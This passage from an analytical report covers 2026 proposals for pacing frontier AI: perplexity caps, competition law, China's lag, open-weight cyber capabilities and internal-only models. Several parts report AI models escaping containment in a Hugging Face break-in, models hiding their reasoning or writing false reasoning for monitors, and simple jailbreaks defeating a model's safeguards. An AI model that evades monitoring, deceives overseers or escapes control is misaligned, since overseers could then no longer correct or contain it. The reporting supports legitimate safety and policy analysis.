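Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

A limit on loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers improve models after pre-training by reinforcement learning, which hardly changes the loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another reasoning model, but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

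OpenAI's own graph supports the same point over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. There was then a large drop in the measure between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so it may be more useful for the next few years than it would have been for the last few.

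Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. If the model in the four-word example gave the last word a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.125, its perplexity would rise from 3.4 to about 11. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme version, in which a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained its model on a somewhat different task, because the company might have honest reasons for doing so.

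The third objection is that if only pre-training is limited, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He still considers loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*).

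Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly, since companies under a cap would put all their effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

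Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep discovering better pre-training methods that they were not allowed to use. Once somebody lifted or broke the limit, capabilities could jump, much as they could with the spare computing power in Altman's 2023 argument. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as one measure among several, because time gained now is valuable even if some of it is lost later.

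### Competition law and the earlier scheme for pausing together

All the stronger versions of pacing require companies to act together, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. If the leading AI companies privately agreed to delay better models, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

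Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI ran into the same obstacle in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who pause related work. They all then study the capability, take precautions, and resume once the work meets agreed safety thresholds. The pause could rest on public pressure, an agreement among the companies, a single auditor who tests all their models, or law. An agreement among the companies raises the most obvious competition problem, and a legal duty raises the least obvious one.

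Coordinated pausing would halt development only after a test finds danger, while the 2026 plans would slow it all the time. The older scheme doesn't hold back development until then, but it relies on a company to report bad news to its competitors and trust them to stop. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a natural occasion for a coordinated pause. OpenAI stopped part of its research that summer, and Amodei later urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own, but no agreement obliged anyone else to pause.

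Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones each company could adopt on its own. Companies that each announce the same limit are on safer legal ground than companies that negotiate one, though a regulator might ask how they all chose the same number. Altman sees September's White House accord, in which the companies agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, as a basis for the discussion. But a voluntary accord cannot exempt anyone from competition law, and this one does little to commit the companies to slowing down. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

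### How far China's progress limits pacing

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them.

That leaves little time for delay. In the 120-day illustration, a 60-day wait for each of three generations uses up 180 days, or about six months, and a 90-day wait uses up 270 days, or about nine. Work with older models would reduce both the time used up and the time gained. The extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is longer than the whole lead, so on his own figures the United States can get it only if China also slows down or the lead grows.

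He proposes to work on both. Tight export controls on chips would make the lead last longer, and talks might make it matter less. He welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House had announced in September. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but it does not commit either side to slowing down. The two policies also partly conflict, because China has less reason to join a slowdown proposed by a country that is trying to keep it behind. Lifland's alternative of pausing first would send a clearer signal but sacrifice much more if China ignored it.

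### The charge of regulatory capture

Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed pacing on the day Amodei published his September essay. Within hours of the essay, David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, raised the issue of *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them, usually to keep out competitors. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Sacks daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their calls to slow down would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season trick.

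By his own test, the companies did fairly well. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models later that month, and Anthropic let in evaluators, postponed its next model and paused general releases, though no law required these steps. The proposed rules also lack some features that a law shaped by industry interests would probably have. Anthropic's June framework covered only companies earning more than $500 million from AI or spending over $1 billion on AI research, so it would not burden a small start-up. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier delays whichever company is ahead and lets those behind catch up.

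Berkowitz suggests a different self-interested motive, which is harder to rule out: publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and a rule of 60 to 90 days is light by comparison. Anthropic also gave up less than the language of sacrifice implies. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the November essay, so investors do not seem to have expected much damage. These points don't make the proposals bad, but they give legislators a reason to treat the companies' numbers as an opening offer.

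### Who should set the pace

Even a sincere proposal leaves a few executives drafting the limits on a technology that affects everyone. Amodei would hand the decision to public bodies. He writes that society must have a say, and he would give an agency the power to stop his own company's training runs. He also wants a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The government never published the criteria it used in handling GPT-5.6, which shows why he asks for such a process. Lifland expects judgements to be disputed under any process, because the science of assessing these risks is immature, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

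Altman and Brockman say less about who would decide. They argue that competition between companies helps prevent a concentration of power and that people must keep control of their future, and they call for shared limits. According to Parekh, they name no government role and no means of enforcement. Larsen and colleagues likewise found no adjudicator in Pachocki's proposal, and they think the proposal would help only if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Without one, each developer would measure its models' perplexity on text it chose and decide for itself when it understood the models well enough to cross the next limit.

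## What the cases share, where they differ and how long restrictions last

In all six cases, a developer slowed one activity and continued others. The cases differ in what set off the restriction, who decided on it and how long it lasted.

| Case | Trigger | What slowed | What continued | Who decided | What would end it | How long | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of fake news, spam and impersonation | Publication of larger versions | Release of smaller versions | OpenAI | A loose schedule, unless misuse appeared | Nine months | Research partners studied the model |
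| Anthropic's scaling policy, applied to Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Tests that could not rule out help with weapons | Answers about such weapons | The release itself | Two Anthropic officers | Evidence that the model was well below the threshold | No known delay; the filters had no end date | Outside experts could comment |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | A jump in hacking ability | Public access | Use by chosen defenders and Anthropic staff | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards, with no stated measure | Nine weeks; longer for hacking functions | Outside testers attacked the safeguards |
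| GPT-5.6, 2026 | A request from US officials | General release | Use by about 20 organisations | OpenAI and US officials | Officials' agreement, by an unpublished standard | 13 days | Government testers |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in, a Critical rating and a second lapse in containment | Parts of training; hacking functions | Smaller runs; release of other functions | OpenAI | New safeguards, with no published pass mark | About two weeks for each of two halts; others unclear | Outside reports after the break-in; testers before release |
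| Pacing plans, late 2026 | AI speeding up AI research; the break-in | Anthropic's next large training run and new general releases | Research and sales of released models | Anthropic now; public agencies under the proposed law | A date for training; better classifiers for releases | At least six weeks for training; open-ended for releases | Evaluators whom Anthropic admits voluntarily |

Two of these restrictions followed from thresholds that the companies had written before they built the models: Anthropic's threshold for weapons and OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. Both thresholds concern abilities that people had predicted and could test for. OpenAI's research halts in July and September came after models had reached the internet when they should not have, which no published threshold covered. Although OpenAI could not have listed every way a model might escape, it could have committed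 beforehand to a procedure for any escape, including who must agree before training restarts.

Developers rarely said how good a safeguard had to be. Anthropic came closest with Opus 4, when it set numerical limits on how much the model could help someone plan a weapon. For Mythos, GPT-5.6 and Astra, the public learned that the developer considered its safeguards good enough when it went ahead with deployment.

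The US government was the only outside party to change a developer's plans. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Both interventions concerned finished models, and officials published no criteria for either. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, by contrast, can examine training and report on it but cannot stop it.

The waits for general release have become much shorter, from nine months for GPT-2 to nine weeks for Mythos and 13 days for GPT-5.6. The change is smaller than it looks, because models now go out of date faster. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 at intervals of 84 and 69 days, so a nine-week wait takes up most of the time that a model is the company's newest. Thirteen days is still short compared with those intervals. Money is probably part of the reason waits have shortened, since OpenAI had no product to sell when it held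 back GPT-2.

### How far behind the followers are

Withholding a dangerous ability protects people only until somebody else offers it without the same restrictions. Open-weight models matter most here because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers test an open-weight model and look up when a closed model first scored as well. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined score for comparing models over time. The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon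 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 64-day figure is the relevant one for a developer deciding how long to hold back a model, because it measures how long it took for an open equivalent to appear. The 93-day figure is the age of the best open capabilities on one date, and it grows daily until the next release.

Other measurements of general ability give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks each kind of model can handle. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

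The choice of test explains some of this spread. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, placed its GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built itself and whose answers had not leaked into training data. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues add in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that a single set of benchmarks can't fairly compare models from different years, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time.

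It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, which suggests the gap is widening.

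### The lag in hacking

Most of the release restrictions of 2026 concerned hacking, where open-weight models have a longer lag behind closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag by giving models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and by having them attack simulated company networks. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the networks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of the order in which models gain these skills than of what a model could do to a well-run company.

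Moonshot's models show how much the lag in general ability can differ from the lag in hacking. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that a new Moonshot model, Kimi K3, rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI then tested whether it could exploit 41 known flaws, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind in general ability when Moonshot published the weights. In hacking, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, which was then five months old, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

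Anthropic had expected a longer lead. In the spring, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that models with similar abilities had arrived. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests.

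They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's figures are close to theirs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5. They put the lag at six to seven months, counted back from October. The lag was a month or two shorter if counted back from the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

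Closed rivals follow much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that many early tests could not distinguish the two models because both scored close to the maximum, and that harder tests later showed Mythos Preview to be much better at building attacks. In October, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public six weeks after Fable 5.1, and the two models tied on Epoch's general index. A company that restricts a model therefore risks losing customers to rivals within weeks. Attackers usually take longer to get similar capabilities, because a closed rival's model gives them little help if its safeguards work.

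### Distillation and computing power

Chinese developers stay this close with far less hardware. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a leading model's answers. This costs less than developing the same skills through trial and error.

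Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). The review shows that the practice is widespread but does not show how many months it saves.

If distillation saves a lot of time, it could help explain why the lag is longer in hacking, because a developer can't copy answers that the leading model refuses to give. Anthropic and OpenAI block most requests for attacks. The Decoder, a technology news site, thinks Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot distilled from Anthropic. That remains a hypothesis. Z.ai also showed that a model can gain hacking skills without distillation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*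 (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 by letting it practise finding flaws in controlled environments.

Restricting access to a model can therefore lengthen the lag before others match it. Outsiders cannot distil a model that only its developer uses, and a small group of vetted partners is easier to watch than the public. Anthropic has also made its public models harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which some had done to extract the model's reasoning.

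Chip policy has a similar effect. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that the company expected a gap of 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule in November because of American limits on overseas data centres and the blocks on distillation. A lag measured in 2026 may therefore be a poor guide to the lag in 2027.

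### A simple model of the head start

Suppose a developer gives defenders a new model and withholds it from everyone else. The defenders' advantage ends when the developer lifts the restriction or when attackers get an equally good model elsewhere, whichever happens first:

useful head start = the shorter of (length of the restriction, time rivals need to catch up)

A hypothetical example shows how much a head start can help defenders. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, the share still open after *t* days is 0.5^(t/60).

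| Restriction lasts | Rivals need | Useful head start | Flaws still open when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 90 days | 90 days | 35% |
| 360 days | 90 days | 90 days | 35% |
| 180 days | 30 days | 30 days | 71% |
| 30 days | 90 days | 30 days | 71% |

Extending the restriction from 180 to 360 days achieves nothing if rivals catch up after 90. Faster repair helps in every row. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every 30 days instead of every 60, a 90-day head start would leave 12.5 percent open, the same as a 180-day head start at the slower rate. Developers can pay for engineers to fix bugs, but they have little control over when a rival catches up.

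Real repairs can be much slower than in the example. In autumn 2026, open-source maintainers were fixing the flaws Anthropic had reported so slowly that, at that pace, about nine in ten of the outstanding flaws would still be open after five months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

The model assumes that attackers have no AI help in finding flaws until rivals catch up, and then have all of it at once. But weaker public AI models already find many flaws, and a thief could end the head start on any day by stealing the weights. The model also assumes that defenders clear a fixed stock of flaws at a steady pace, but programmers keep adding new flaws, and some old ones are in devices that nobody updates.

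Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a while, which the model leaves out. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive it, and the fix shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions they tried, for about $1,000 of computing each, though similar attempts on Chrome failed. They advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them.

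How long rivals take to follow is partly their own choice. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards, and it gave selected security partners access in the meantime. This staged release by a follower gave every defender two more weeks before the weights became available.

A more pessimistic commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on tightening the security of their own and companies' systems. The lag figures support the prediction that such models will spread, but restrictions can still help by giving governments and companies some time to tighten security.

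The arithmetic suits software better than the other cases because people can count software flaws and patch them. An extra 90 days does little to protect against a biological weapon if vaccines and treatments take years to develop. A pause in training gives researchers time to work on alignment, but nobody knows how much of that work remains.

### Models that only the developer uses

All these lags start from the day a closed model became publicly available. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview 15 weeks before the public got a version of it.

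*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. People inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

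The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common a view is among the staff of two large companies. Some may have spoken because they were losing an internal argument. Still, the companies' public statements fit the account. OpenAI had reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and had shelved an upgrade that failed its alignment tests. Anthropic had put new general releases on hold.

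An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers how it uses models itself. The Hugging Face break-in supports the first point, since at least one of the models involved was unreleased. Withholding a model from the public keeps criminals from using it but doesn't stop the model itself from misbehaving. An internal model has fewer users than a public one, but it may work on the developer's source code and have huge amounts of computing power, and testers sometimes run it with reduced safeguards.

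Some people see internal-only models as a solution. The company would keep its strongest model in-house and sell products built on it, for example in science and mathematics, much as Anthropic already sells security scans by Mythos. The public would get many of the benefits, and attackers would have much less access to the model's capabilities. But independent researchers could not test the model, and defenders could not learn what kind of attack to prepare for.

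A permanent gap of this kind can grow even if the company never lengthens its delays. Suppose a developer always releases a model 120 days after finishing it. Its lead over the public, measured in model generations, is roughly the delay divided by the time it takes to build a generation. If each generation takes 120 days, the company is one generation ahead. If AI research tools cut that to 60 days, it is two generations ahead, and at 30 days it is four ahead.

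The gap between the company's private and public models could widen further because the company can use its newest private model to build the next one, which shortens the time per generation. Stronger models may also need more safety work before release, which lengthens the delay. With a delay of 180 days and a new generation every 30 days, the newest private model would be six generations ahead of the public one.

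A restriction on internal use would instead reduce the company's lead over the public. If the company also had to wait 14 days before using each new model for research, and could do nothing useful in that time, a 30-day generation would take 44 days. With the original 120-day delay, its lead would fall from four generations to fewer than three. In practice the effect would be smaller, as with the other waiting periods.

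Competition limits the gap between private and released models for now. A company that keeps its best model private loses sales when a rival releases an equally good one, and it needs those sales to pay for the next training run. That pressure would weaken if all the leading developers decided their newest models were too dangerous to sell, or if a company earned enough from discoveries or finished products made with a private model. Outsiders would have trouble noticing either change, since developers choose which unreleased models to describe.

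## Are these policies accelerationist?

Amodei's September essay drew attacks from both sides. Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in a conservative American outlet, told technology executives to "shut up and code" and warned that slowing down would give away the American lead over China. Two weeks later, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) complained that the same companies had "stepped on the gas" since 2023 and advised readers to ignore their statements about risk. Both critics could cite real decisions, since OpenAI had halted training runs and released new models in the same month. Whether the policies are accelerationist depends on what the word means and what the policies are compared with.

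### Accelerationism, its offshoots and the pause

"Accelerationism" began as a critical term, which Benjamin Noys used in 2010 for a strand of philosophy that aimed to get beyond capitalism by speeding it up. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek reclaimed it for the political left in a 2013 manifesto, as *A Marxist heresy?* recounts. The AI movement that later adopted the word is also enthusiastic about speed but doesn't share the earlier opposition to capitalism.

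That movement is *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc. The physicist Guillaume Verdon and his co-writers set out its principles online in 2022. They argued that physics favours civilisations that capture and use ever more energy, that markets and technology are part of this process, and that people should help it along. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a more practical argument that AI will save lives, so slowing it down will lead to deaths it could have prevented. A Techdirt critique, which Pam (2025) reposted as *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, gives the movement's slogan as "accelerate or die" and objects that the movement presents the technology's course as inevitable.

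Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed *defensive accelerationism*, or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic, because he fears a small group controlling powerful AI. In a follow-up in January 2025, he suggested developing the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. This is a far stronger restriction than Anthropic or OpenAI has proposed, although Buterin describes his position as a kind of accelerationism.

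The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar idea in 2002 under the name *differential technological development*. It means slowing dangerous technologies, above all those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against such threats. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned it into a principle for funders and regulators in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They care about the order in which technologies arrive, and want three kinds to come early:

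- safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous
- defensive technologies, which limit the harm it can do
- substitutes, which offer similar benefits at less risk

Anthropic uses something like all three with Mythos and Fable: classifiers, software patches, and a weaker model that answers restricted questions. But the principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to vaccines and viruses, because the same weights can be used to repair code or attack it. Developers therefore differentiate by user and by function. Project Glasswing fits the defensive part of Buterin's idea well, but it fits the decentralised part badly because one company chose the defenders.

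People who favour a pause want frontier AI development to stop, even if other AI work continues. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, whereas Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed.

### Motive, target and net effect

Somebody who calls a policy accelerationist may be making any of these claims:

- **Motive:** the people behind it want AI to advance faster.
- **Target:** it speeds something up, such as the repair of software or the public's access to a model.
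- **Net effect:** the most capable models arrive sooner than they would have without it.

A policy can fit one description of accelerationism and not another. A chief executive may want a slower race and still build at full speed, because a company that slowed alone would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry this way. An executive who wants rapid progress may also slow down, because an accident would cause a longer delay than caution does.

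The net effect is the hardest of the three to judge because it requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose some capability would arrive in January 2028 with no new rules, in March 2028 under a law with waiting periods, and in January 2031 under an international pause. The law delays the capability by two months compared with no rules but brings it forward by 34 months compared with the pause. Opponents of regulation make the first comparison and conclude that the law slows development, while pause advocates tend to make the second and conclude that it lets the race continue.

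Whether these policies should be compared with a pause depends on whether a pause was ever politically possible, which can't be settled by measuring a company's speed. If a pause was never possible, comparing a modest restriction with one is pointless. But if companies' modest restrictions helped make a pause impossible, by persuading governments that the companies had the danger under control, then a pause is the right comparison.

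People also mean different speeds by "fast". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that opponents of the July employees' letter want AI to go fast, but that the progress they picture is "not all that fast," though it is very fast by historical standards. Someone who rejects pacing and expects AI to transform the economy over twenty years may be picturing slower change than someone who expects it in three years and wants to stretch it to six.

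Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, defines pacing as choosing a speed, which could mean going faster when security and resilience are good enough. He considers a pause a blunder, because AI development might resume later in a worse position. By his definition, pacing is neither accelerationist nor decelerationist until somebody sets the speed. The proposals of 2026 are less neutral, because they include waits, limits and powers to block, and none would require a company to speed up.

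### Could slowing down be faster?

On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), which argues that accelerationists should want pacing. Its slogan is "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This adapts a saying about physical skill, which means that hurried movements lead to fumbles that waste more time than hurrying saves. In AI, a fumble could be a break-in, a recall or a public backlash that stops work for months. Rao is not a member of the AI safety movement, and in *EA Safety* (2026) he places himself outside the effective altruist and rationalist circles from which much of it grew.

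Simple arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose a developer that rushes loses a share *h* of its working time to forced halts, while a paced developer works at a fraction *r* of full speed and never has to stop. The paced developer gets further if

*r* > 1 − *h*

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning and its eleven-day halt in September total 25 days, or 16 percent of the time from July through November. Pacing that prevented both would have saved time overall only if it had slowed OpenAI by less than 16 percent. The real limit is lower, because neither halt stopped all of the company's research. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 18 days in June, but that interrupted sales of a finished model, and the company's research could continue.

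Halts of this size justify only mild pacing on accelerationist grounds. The case is much stronger if a disaster could bring a long stop. Suppose that governments would respond to a disaster by banning frontier training for five years, and that pacing lowers the chance of such a disaster from 15 percent to 5. Pacing then cuts the risk of losing 60 months by 10 percentage points, which saves six months on average. An accelerationist who believed these invented numbers should accept Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but should refuse a delay of a year.

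The argument depends on how governments would respond to an accident, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Hugging Face break-in led to calls for a ban, but the White House responded with a voluntary accord. An accelerationist could conclude that developers can survive a backlash, and that fighting bans in Washington would set them back less than slowing down.

A much older argument favors faster work on capabilities, also for the sake of smooth progress. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes a case for slowing, but it lists the objection that faster capabilities work now might make progress smoother, or force it to be slower later. Altman's 2023 argument about spare computing power was of this type. It concerns a jump after a delay, whereas Rao's slogan is about the disruption from not delaying. Both dangers could be real, and a restriction could reduce one while adding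 to the other. A company that delays a large training run for security work gains time to prevent an accident, but its researchers may have better methods and more chips by the time the run starts.

Smooth progress may matter less than either argument assumes. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes a historical pattern, taken from the writer Perez, in which a new technology goes through a speculative frenzy, a bubble and a collapse before society absorbs it. If this pattern holds, crashes have not stopped technologies from spreading, though they may have slowed them.

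### The race to the top

Amodei gives a different reason for a cautious company to build frontier models. In his November essay, he describes a *race to the top*, in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and then lets something like market pressure spread it to the rest of the industry. He carefully distinguishes this from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

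Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits join because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar influence, and rivals can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

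He concedes that although a leader pulls others up with more force, "being ahead also accelerates the field." He adds in a footnote that the method still works to some extent, but less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that both concessions count against him. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and it induces its rivals to do both. He would consider that a reasonable trade if the "top" were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but he thinks it is "woefully inadequate". He also argues that if a company can pull others up from second place, it has less need to be first. Finally, he suspects that some of the hiring evidence is flattery, since a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known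 for.

The disagreement is over whether the extra caution a lead produces among rivals outweighs the extra speed it causes. Amodei says Anthropic's record supports the strategy but doesn't estimate either effect. Mowshowitz's objection doesn't depend on an estimate, because he thinks Anthropic's practices would be inadequate even if every company fully adopted them. His objection would fail if alignment turned out to be mostly a matter of careful engineering, which he thinks Amodei believes.

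Pause advocates can go further and argue that selective restraint makes the race look respectable. A company that withholds its most dangerous functions implies that the rest are safe to build and sell. A legislator who sees thresholds, evaluators and safety reports may conclude that someone is already managing the risks. Campos made a related objection in 2023, that the phrase "responsible scaling" assumes scaling will continue.

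Amodei's hiring story supports this criticism as well as his own view. If responsible practices attract talented people to Anthropic, they also help one of the leading AI developers recruit. The reply is that many of those people would otherwise build models for a less careful employer. Some surely would, but others might have gone into academic research, government or another field. Nobody has published figures on what they would have done.

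Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to sell shares. He concludes that people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. A government could act on that conclusion without stopping AI development, so the objection to companies setting their own limits is not by itself an argument for a pause.

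### The case against slowing anything

Opponents of regulation start from the harm that delay causes, which Amodei's own September essay illustrates. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a few months' delay could lead to a great many deaths among people who had no say in it, while the accident it is meant to prevent may never happen.

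A pacing advocate can accept all of this and still think the delay worthwhile, because a catastrophe would also cost lives and might prevent the cures. But the argument shifts the burden of proof to the advocate. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, argues that the July letter rests on three claims, all of which must be true: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and the option to slow down is a good way to address them. Someone could accept that the risks are serious and still prefer stronger defences to slower progress.

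David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, thinks that after the Hugging Face break-in it is "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some raw power for reliability. In a post that the Washington Free Beacon quotes, he says that companies already face enormous product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He thinks the two companies should make this change without asking for a cartel or a government approval process.

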